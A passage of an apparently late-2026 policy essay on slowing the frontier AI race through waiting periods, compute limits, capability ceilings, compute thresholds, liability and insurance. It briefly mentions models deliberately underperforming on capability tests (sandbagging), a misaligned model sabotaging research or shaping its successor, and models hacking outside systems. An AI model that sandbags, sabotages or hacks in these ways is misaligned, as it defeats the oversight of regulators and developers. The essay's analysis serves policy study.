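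Finally, a monopolist has less reason to please its users. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025, and a company without rivals probably wouldn't have cut its prices so quickly. A monopoly would also weaken the race to the top in the kinds of safety that buyers notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expects fierce competition to produce considerable investment in preventing many types of accident, because safety is often hard to separate from product quality, but not in preventing catastrophes. Having fewer companies could therefore mean more everyday failures but a lower chance of disaster.

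### Should merger decisions count the race?

An authority reviewing a merger normally asks how it will affect prices, quality and innovation, and counts slower innovation against the deal. If it accepted the racing models, it would have to treat some of that slowdown as a benefit. The recent cases involving Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft concern access, tying and switching, and none would combine two frontier developers, so they are not good tests of this.

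Suppose two of three frontier companies asked to merge. In Gan's model, going from three companies to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%. Without a merger, a common rule that delays all three by at most twelve months lowers it to 47%. A fairly modest rule therefore reduces the risk more than the merger does, and customers keep all three suppliers. A government can also relax a rule if the danger turns out to be small, whereas separating two merged companies is slow and difficult.

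The model probably also overstates how much a merger would reduce risk, because it compares two companies with three of the same size, as if one had closed down. A merged company would keep both sets of chips, and in Gan's model doubling the compute used for research makes progress about 40% faster. The merger could still reduce risk by combining two safety teams or by creating a leader secure enough to slow down. An authority would have to judge these effects for the particular companies, and most of its information would come from executives who wanted the deal approved.

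Race effects are a better argument against a break-up that would create another frontier developer than against other antitrust remedies. If trailing developers already hold prices down, splitting a leading company in two might save customers little while adding a competitor to the race. Most antitrust remedies don't add a developer. Opening WhatsApp to other assistants changes which products reach users, and separating a cloud business from an AI laboratory leaves the number of laboratories the same.

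Remedies can still affect the race by changing companies' resources. If action against Nvidia made chips cheaper, every frontier company could afford more of them. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, AGI would then arrive sooner regardless of the number of companies, and it would also be more dangerous if there were already more companies than the critical number.

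## What rules would slow capability development directly?

During 2026, Dario Amodei's proposals for regulation shifted towards earlier stages of a model's development. In June he called for outside testing before a company could release a model. In September he proposed three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, limits agreed between companies and governments in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian states, above all China. On 30 November he outlined a federal law with five principles. Companies would assess their own risks, submit to testing and audits, let evaluators work inside the company, wait before using a new model to build the next one, and control the pace of frontier development.

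Others have proposed stricter versions, including rules on how companies divide their compute. The US government has so far blocked a few releases and signed a voluntary accord.

### Approval before release

In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed regulating AI in a way modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. An outside tester would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

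Developers could most easily get around this rule by keeping their best system for internal use, like the prototype involved in July's breach at Hugging Face, and submitting a weaker one for approval. If they choose and pay the testers, they can also look for lenient ones.

Approval still slows the race a little, because a company that can't sell a model gains less from finishing it early. By November, Amodei also wanted to require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and to let the government block either step. Lifland (2026) supports that power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, but expects many disputed judgment calls because the science of measuring these risks is immature.

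### The blocked models of summer 2026

The government has already blocked models, though without the orderly process that Amodei described. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump delayed signing that version after the industry and David Sacks objected, according to an adviser quoted by PPC Land.

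Ten days after the order, on 12 June, officials called Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw its most advanced models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they cited a national security concern but did not define it. The Commerce Department's tests of Fable 5 had found nothing significant, and OpenAI's best model had the same worrying capabilities.

The department relied partly on a 2018 law that allows interim export controls on emerging technologies, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Just Security, a legal publication, found it unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Newsday reported that when the government lifted the restrictions some weeks later, Fable 5 became widely available, but Mythos 5 went only to American organisations the government had approved.

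Neither company liked the process. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", according to Newsday. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request and said that this kind of approval should not "become the long-term default", Stratfor reported.

The episode shows the risk of giving governments broad discretion, since one that can block a model on a few hours' notice, without giving reasons, can also use that power against a company it dislikes. The AI Futures Project argues that limits on compute are safer in this respect because they apply equally to every frontier company and exceptions would be easier to catch. The summer's measures also did little to slow development, since companies could still train their next models.

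### Making a new model wait

Amodei has proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones for an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for 14 days in research aimed at making later models more capable.

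Suppose a company produces a new model every 120 days. If all work on the next model stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 134 days, a 60-day wait to 180 and a 90-day wait to 210. Three generations would then take about 13, 18 or 21 months instead of 12.

But researchers could keep working with the previous model. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, a company that waits w days still does as much work as it would have done in w/s days with the new model. The delay is therefore w − w/s, or w(1 − 1/s), days. The table shows this delay for a four-month cycle.

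| Wait | Delay if all work stops | Delay if the new model doubles research speed | Delay if it adds 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 days (12%) | 7 days (6%) | 3 days (2%) |
| 60 days | 60 days (50%) | 30 days (25%) | 12 days (10%) |
| 90 days | 90 days (75%) | 45 days (38%) | 18 days (15%) |

The last column is probably the most accurate today. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If the comparison is with no AI help, the gain in speed from one model to the next must be less than a doubling, and a waiting period takes away only that gain.

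The delay shrinks further if the company would have spent part of the wait testing the model anyway. Large training runs also take weeks of computing no matter how good the research assistant is. But delays accumulate over several generations of models and grow as models do more of the research.

Lifland used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the cumulative effect. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians with wide uncertainty, based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

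That assumption matters because the law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid the law by making many small upgrades or by describing a capability experiment as a safety test. Auditors would need to check whether a model was helping with AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks is feasible with some practice. Anthropic's own wait is even easier to get around, since it doesn't stop a rival from using a newly released Claude model in its own research.

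In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait, perhaps nine months. The public would then probably get a new model before the company's researchers could use it to build the next one. The longer wait would also delay any chance for a misaligned model to sabotage research or shape its successor. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much have little reason to object to such a rule, because even a long wait causes almost no delay if s stays close to 1.

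### Anthropic's training delay and its critics

Amodei also disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

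The postponement is much less significant as a way of slowing AI. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers kept working, so the training run will presumably start with better methods than it would have had in November. The postponement may also put Anthropic at only a modest competitive disadvantage. If Anthropic finished Gan's takeoff period six weeks behind two evenly matched rivals, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 31%. The security work may well be worth more than the delay.

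The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait almost absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude will bring AI past the point where Anthropic can stop it. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, assuming no progress happens during them. If each new model makes research 25% faster, the waits add only about 17 days rather than his 84, which strengthens his complaint.

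Häggström also rejects Amodei's condition for the longer wait. Amodei wants the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days but won't impose this on Anthropic alone. Häggström thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should delay or stop regardless of what others do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the race to the top itself. He considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate" and thinks that a company racing towards superintelligence to set an example draws others into the race.

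Amodei answers that pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. Gan's results support part of each position. One company that almost stops capability research lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, only about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. That difference is a good reason to want the rule, but the reduction is still large enough to make rivals' carrying on a weak excuse for doing very little. Fourteen days is far less restraint than Gan's calculation assumes.

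### Dividing up the compute

The AI Futures Project's plan limits the resources for research. Its simplest option is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. A less drastic option would require them to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, a tenth of what the racing companies use in Gan's model.

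Auditors with extensive access would check that the compute assigned to customers was used to serve them. A company might try to do its research through a friendly customer, which could use the model to generate training data and send it back. Under the plan, companies would therefore agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might suffice to verify compliance if the penalties were harsh enough.

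The safety minimum is harder to enforce, because much research improves both safety and capability. Companies would therefore have to publish the results and code from all work done with their safety compute, except for details that the auditors let them withhold. Anyone who used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the findings with every rival, so auditors would not have to separate safety research from capability research.

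However, companies may be unwilling to run safety experiments on their secret production systems, where the results would be most relevant, if they have to publish them. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules were working.

Gan didn't analyse this plan, but his formulas give a rough idea of its effects. If capability research gets 5% of compute, the takeoff period lasts about 33 months instead of 18. Cutting capability research to a tenth of its compute reduces its speed to about a third, and the companies' total compute keeps growing, so the period lasts less than twice as long. With safety research still at 5%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%. Raising safety research to 25% as well lowers it to roughly 12%.

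The AI Futures Project assumes that some of the safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as another 5% of compute would. On that assumption, the takeoff period lasts about 28 months and the risk is roughly 19%.

Another weakness of a fixed share, which the AI Futures Project acknowledges, is that it slows progress mostly at lower levels of capability, when extra time is less valuable. In Gan's model, about 14 of the 15 extra months come before the halfway point between automated engineering and superhuman science, and only about one comes after it, where most of the danger lies. The early months still help because safety researchers keep learning, but a rule that tightened as models improved would be better. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities regularly and adjust the minimums.

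### Limiting the rate of progress

A government could also limit the rate of progress by setting a ceiling on capability that rises at a fixed pace. The ceiling would apply to every company's best model, including unreleased ones. The government would need a common measure of capability, and the AI Futures Project suggests a combined benchmark score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably with some private tests that companies can't prepare for.

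A company close to the ceiling might train its models to do badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers could probably detect this by training the model further on the relevant tasks. They could also use AI auditors to search the company's research for signs of sandbagging.

Under Amodei's version of pacing, companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. The AI Futures Project's August plan included a similar option, in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company's operations and the government sets a maximum. In its example the average is roughly 1% a month. For comparison, the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft is one in a billion per flight hour.

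A risk limit gives companies a reason to choose safer designs, since a company that lowers its risk can move faster. But risk estimates depend on judgment, so companies would press the assessors for lower numbers, and a hostile government could press for higher ones. In August the AI Futures Project thought a risk limit was probably the ideal system if the government had time to prepare it. By December Lifland preferred limits on research compute to Amodei's approach, at least for now. That preference seems right while nobody can estimate the risks reliably, because auditors can count chips.

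OpenAI says that democratic governments should set the pace, but none of the main requirements in its own blueprint for federal law limits speed by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identifies the most important ones as severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and conditions on government procurement. The institute argues that these requirements have to come in sequence and depend on groundwork that the blueprint leaves out, although they look like a list of separate duties.

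### Evaluators inside the companies

All these rules except release approval govern what happens inside a company, so enforcing them requires inspectors with access to the company. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

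The comparison with banking makes the present arrangement look stronger than it is. Bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it. METR can report a problem, but it can't order anyone to stop a training run. Amodei's proposed law would require every frontier company to admit evaluators and would give the government the power to block training.

Even evaluators with a legal right of access could miss a project that a company ran through a contractor or kept out of its ordinary records. There may also be too few qualified people to inspect every company. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative proposal published with the June essay, asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have enough funding and access.

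### An accord on audits

On 29 September, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

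- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. The accord has no penalties, creates no legal duties and sets no limit on the speed of development. Companies don't have to publish the audit results either. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start".

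On the same day, Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, the warnings failed because nobody made the executives act on them. Under the accord, the board committee is responsible for making executives act, but the public cannot tell whether it does.

Gan examines what audits could achieve if they led every company to spend much more on safety. He sets the share of compute for safety and lets companies choose how much to spend on capability research:

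| Compute for safety | Compute for research when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Safety research makes fast development less dangerous, so companies race faster. Another month of delay prevents less harm than before, while a month's lead over rivals is worth just as much. Each company therefore does more capability research until the two balance again or it runs out of compute.

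This response explains only part of the remaining risk. If the companies kept research at 50% while raising safety to 25%, Gan's formulas would put the risk at about 46%, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. Even that estimate may be too high, because companies that spend 75% on research and 25% on safety have nothing left for customers. Gan's model allows this only because it leaves out revenue.

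Most of the remaining danger comes from how fast the companies were already developing capabilities. With the same 25% for safety, limiting capability research to 5% of compute lowers the risk to between 12% and 19%. Audits are still worth having, and they could prevent accidents in ways that Gan doesn't model, for example by finding a hole in a test environment before an AI agent does. But they don't replace a limit on how fast companies develop capabilities.

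### Bills in Congress

The accord leaves open turning its four layers into law. Gan points out that this would make them binding but still let each company choose its own speed.

Anthropic's June proposal would go further than the accord by letting the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic also wants to avoid giving regulators overly broad or heavy-handed powers.

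The effect of such a law would depend on what the government had to prove. If it had to show that a catastrophe was imminent, it could rarely act. A company that ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month would be extremely dangerous over several years, but in any given month the government could hardly show that one was imminent.

In November Amodei again called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. A federal law could override state laws, but he argues that it should set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on state laws and liability.

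The three bills Amodei endorses by name (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) deal with China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and would not slow American companies. His five principles are still only an outline, and someone would have to turn them into a bill for the Congress that takes office in January 2027.

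## Can compute thresholds pick out the models that matter?

Amodei's June proposal depends on a compute threshold but doesn't specify its level. Laws in the European Union and California do, as does a New York law that takes effect in January 2027. All three count the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. This count identifies the largest training runs fairly well, but it is a much poorer guide to who is ahead in a race, and a fixed threshold becomes less useful every year.

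### Why regulators count computation

Regulators want to know how dangerous a model will be before a company builds it, but nobody can measure that. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives four reasons to use training computation as a substitute. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. A company can estimate the amount before training and knows it before release. Outsiders, such as the cloud provider that rents out the chips, may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. Computation is also expensive, so a high enough threshold affects only companies with a lot of money.

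The estimate takes one line of arithmetic. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token of training text, the computer performs about six operations per parameter, two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The rule of thumb is therefore:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. (Many models use only some of their parameters, the active ones, for each token.) That is above the European threshold of 10^25 and below the American threshold of 10^26. The same model would need about 42 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold.

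An auditor can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Suppose the company used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of their capacity. Together they would do 8 × 10^18 operations a second and finish the run in about 52 days. If the records show that the chips trained this model for 150 days, the true total is just over 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues list this kind of cross-check as a possible way to verify what companies declare.

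Any compute threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold sharply divides companies into those it covers and those it doesn't. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny.

### The legal thresholds in December 2026

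| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force |
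| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to California, but with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement from companies above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is about as capable as the most advanced ones and could pose a "systemic risk". A company can contest this with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the Commission can also designate an equally capable model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold without a new law.

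Companies must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that notification can come at the planning stage, because developers allocate chips well before a large run begins. Early notice would help a government that wanted to pace development, but companies don't need permission to start a run. The Commission could delay a release, because since 2 August it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

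SB 53 applies to a company once it starts training a model it intends to take past 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the text, shows that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These rules make the law more relevant to the race than one that covers only releases.

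New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definitions as California. It also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing one is closer to registering than to getting a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Breaches of the main duties carry fines of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, an amount Anthropic took in about every 25 minutes in the third quarter.

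At the federal level, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it. Federal rules on investment abroad also use training computation, but they apply to investors, not developers. Amodei's proposal would go further than either state law because it would let the government block a model's release.

None of the three laws limits how quickly companies can develop models, so a company that files every report on time can start training its next model as soon as it has the chips.

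### Fixed lines in a growing industry

The European threshold dates from December 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in three years, so the threshold would now have to be about 6 × 10^26 to keep its original position relative to the frontier.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the European line in the coming months, which is probably more than the 10 to 20 for which Erben and colleagues think the method works best. The available estimate for the American line is of companies rather than models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts about five to eight under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The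 revenue test will keep the number of large developers down for a while, but a line at 10^26 will have the same problem as one at 10^25 only about 20 months later.

Lawmakers knew that compute thresholds would become outdated. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper that shares its main title with the study by Erben and colleagues, advised regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. Updating has been slow. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher European threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026 a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, but by April the Commission had not committed to a change. The amending law, in force since July and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus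 on AI* (2026), did not change the threshold.

California deliberately made it harder to change which developers its bill covers. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators removed the attorney general's power to make such changes. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

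As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models can fall below the threshold, and raising it makes this problem worse. Goldstein and Salib cite training costs halving every eight months. If that came entirely from using less computation, a model that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would take only about 4 × 10^23 three years later. A single threshold therefore couldn't both catch every model above a fixed level of danger, which would require lowering it more than twentyfold over that period, and keep up with the leading models, which would require raising it 64-fold.

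### Capability that the count leaves out

Distillation means training a smaller model on the output of a stronger one. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generates 5 trillion tokens of training text for a student model with 30 billion parameters. Training the student takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold, although the student may gain much of the teacher model's skill. The AI Act's preamble also counts computation spent on generating synthetic data. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating the text adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to about half the threshold.

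The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The amended definition doesn't mention distillation.

Reinforcement learning counts towards the American total, but a small amount of it can make a large difference. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), the extra training that lets a model benefit from longer reasoning can improve performance significantly with very little computation. The model then gains more from reasoning for longer or trying a problem repeatedly, and no training threshold counts that computation. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference through inference. Erben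 and colleagues, who defend thresholds, also find that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened.

The omission is especially serious if AI does much of the research. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of the same 400-billion-parameter model as research agents for a year, each producing 50 tokens a second. They would use about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times what it took to train the model. Their work could considerably shorten the time to the next model, but little of this compute would count towards any threshold unless the agents' output became training data.

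Ansari proposes regulating inference as well and rates 20 ways to monitor it, verify it or enforce limits on it. Fifteen rely on technology that large providers already use commercially. However, the ratings only show that the technology exists, and Ansari finds it ready only if the company running the model cooperates. The most important case for the race is a frontier company using its own agents for research. A regulator could rely on cooperation least there, because the same company would be running the model, using it and reporting on it.

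### Runs that nobody checks

Regulators get their compute figures from the companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to confirm these figures or check that a company has disclosed all its large runs. Even an honest report may be wrong, because some companies don't track exactly how much compute they use. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters, which would help with both undeclared runs and inaccurate reports.

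A company could also split its training into stages. California and New York block the simplest version of this by counting later training toward the original total. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the model in the example, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A second company could therefore use more than 10^25 FLOP to improve that model without exceeding a third, although the same amount used to train a new model would cross the threshold. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission might still object.

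Companies currently have little reason to cheat, because the rules mostly require them to assess and report, and a company that wants to look responsible may do much of this anyway. If crossing the threshold meant waiting three months or asking permission to train, a company would have a strong reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^25. A threshold that works well enough for disclosure could therefore fail as a trigger for rules that slow development.

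### Measuring models or measuring companies

SB 53 lists some qualities that a better definition should have. A company should be able to tell before training whether the law covers it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. The table compares the main options on whether companies can tell before training and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | What it can miss in a race |
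|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of one model | Yes | Partly, from chip and cloud records | Distillation, efficient training, internal research agents |
| Measured capability | No | Yes, if they can test unreleased models | Anything a company does before the test |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Well-funded companies with few sales |
| Company research spending | Mostly | Partly, from audited accounts | Research that a company books as something else |
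| Company research compute | Mostly | Partly, with inspectors inside | Unusually efficient newcomers |

Capability is closest to what regulators care about. The AI Act already lets the Commission classify a model by its benchmark results, and a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, proposes a dual trigger that combines capability tests with safety tests. But a model must be at least partly trained before it can be tested, and by then the company may be using it for research. The result also depends on the tools and computing time the testers give the model, so two competent testers could place it on opposite sides of the threshold. Sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, could also distort the result.

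Revenue is much easier to check, but it measures commercial success. If a new laboratory with $10 billion from investors and no product trained a model above 10^26 operations, SB 53 would make it a frontier developer. Without revenue, though, it would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of risks from internal use. A company that sells nothing and puts everything into research could be one of the most dangerous competitors in a race. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so it is slow to cover a company that grows quickly.

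Legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) criticises revenue thresholds for doing little for safety and notes that start-ups dispute whether the exemptions spare them. The objection is stronger against a revenue-only test than against the state laws, which use revenue to decide which frontier developers have extra duties.

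A threshold based on research spending would cover a laboratory that has no product. But companies have some freedom in what they call research, and a dollar buys more computation every year. They also use the same chips for research and for serving customers, so accountants would have to divide the cost between the two. If inspectors are going to examine how a company uses its chips, they may as well count the computation directly.

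### A trigger for a race

Suppose company A trains one model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses the rest of its chips to serve customers. Company B trains five models with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each and uses the best one for its own research. Only A exceeds the American threshold, but B has used two and a half times as much training compute, has had five chances to learn from its mistakes and is probably making faster progress. In Gan's model too, a company's speed depends on how much compute it devotes to capability research, regardless of how it divides that compute into runs.

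A trigger designed for the race should therefore cover companies. A regulator could add up the compute each company uses to develop models in a year, including failed experiments, unreleased models and AI research agents, then cover every company with at least a tenth of the largest total. If the leader used 10^28 FLOP in one year, the cut-off would be 10^27 FLOP. If the leader's total then quadrupled in a year, in line with recent growth in training runs, the cut-off would rise to 4 × 10^27 FLOP without new legislation. The regulator would have to publish the cut-off in advance, because companies don't know each other's totals.

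A tenth may be too high, since followers have often come close to the frontier on far smaller budgets. If the rule limited speed, missing one of them would be a serious mistake, because that company could keep racing while the others held back, and the others would then have good reason to demand an end to the limit. The regulator would therefore need the power to add a company based on its models' capabilities, much as the Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold.

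Counting research compute requires the same inspectors as enforcing rules on how companies divide their chips, and companies could try to evade both by passing off research as work for customers. Until those inspectors exist, the American laws are a practical starting point. A single run above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, but most of the duties apply only to its models above that threshold. Legislators could keep this test and extend the duties to all of the company's capability research, so that company B could not escape them after its first large run by going back to smaller ones.

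## Can policy weaken the incentive to race without limiting speed?

A government could change what companies gain by going fast and still let them choose their own speed. In Gan's model, companies hurry because they want the prize for commercial leadership and because they bear only part of the hazard their speed adds. Liability, insurance and taxes make them bear more of the hazard, while promises to share profits shrink the prize. Publishing research would, in theory, do both. Safety subsidies and chip prices work less directly, by changing how much safety a company can afford.

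### Charging for the risk

The earlier example with three companies gives an idea of how large a tax on speed would have to be. A company that delayed by a month on its own lost $3.5 billion, while its two rivals gained about $2 billion each. The company had no reason to count those gains. A tax of $4 billion for each month of speed would roughly match them, and delaying would then leave the company $0.5 billion better off. A tax that also covered harm to the public would have to be much larger.

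Liability law makes companies pay for harm after it happens, by letting victims sue. Nobody has to estimate the risk in advance, but a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and a $20 billion precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save the public $50 billion in expected damage but save the company only $2.5 billion in expected payouts, so the company has no financial reason to take it. In Gan's model, a catastrophe wipes out every company, which would leave a court with nothing to seize.

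In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company asks whether AI companies could pay a $20 billion claim, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. In mid-2025 he thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, that many start-ups couldn't, and that OpenAI was hard to judge. His figures are now out of date, as Anthropic alone raised four times the amount of such a claim when it listed in November 2026. Liability can therefore probably deter the largest companies from risking a $20 billion accident, but it would still do little to deter them from risking a $10 trillion one.

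Insurance makes a company pay something before an accident. An insurer can charge more for risky conduct, inspect the company and refuse to cover it. But an insured company has less reason to be careful, and the premium may be small. If the chance of a $20 billion claim is 1% a year, the expected payout is $200 million a year, roughly a day of Anthropic's revenue. A premium near that level wouldn't slow anyone down, so most of the effect would have to come from the insurer's conditions.

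Trout therefore wants a narrow mandate that would require frontier companies to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual insurer that they own together, and bar them from insuring themselves. The mutual could also fund safety research that no company wants to pay for alone because its rivals would benefit too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a similar mutual, citing the one that insures American nuclear plants. It also suggests that the rest of the industry should cover whatever a company can't pay after a catastrophe, which would give every company a reason to object to a reckless rival. For disasters too large for these arrangements to cover, Trout suggests that the government charge premiums itself, in effect a tax on risk.

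### What a minimum standard adds

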